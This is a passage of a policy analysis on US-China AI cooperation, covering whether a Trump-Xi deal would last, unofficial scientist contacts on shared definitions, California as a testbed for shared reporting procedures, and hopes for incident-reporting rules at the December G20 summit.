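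But a deal that depends on two leaders' friendship may not outlast their time in office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about when negotiations begin in Plan A, and the plan's limits would have to last more than a decade. Officials and inspectors would need to keep the agreement going under presidents who had no part in making it.

Unofficial contacts may be better suited to this. Tsinghua CISS reports that American and Chinese scientists and policy experts have quietly kept meeting despite the tensions. They discuss loss of control, cyberattacks and biological threats, and try to agree on what basic terms mean. They can't commit their governments to anything, but they could supply the definitions that the incident channel still lacks.

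Yuyuan Tantian spoke to people connected with AI in both countries and judged the prospects for cooperation better than a few months earlier. One of those people, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested that California could try out cooperation first, because Washington might move slowly. California is home to several leading developers and already regulates frontier AI, so it could test shared reporting procedures, though it couldn't relax federal chip controls or speak for the American armed forces.

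In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised against ruling the two leaders out. That still seems reasonable for a working hotline or a published red line on military AI, but neither government has publicly made the other an offer on pacing or pausing AI development.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to divide their time between AI, tariff cuts and the expiring trade truce. If they published a definition of a reportable incident and a deadline for reporting it, the channel would have its first public rules. A Chinese statement confirming Bessent's account of the military agreement would also be significant, and would require no new negotiations if his account is accurate.
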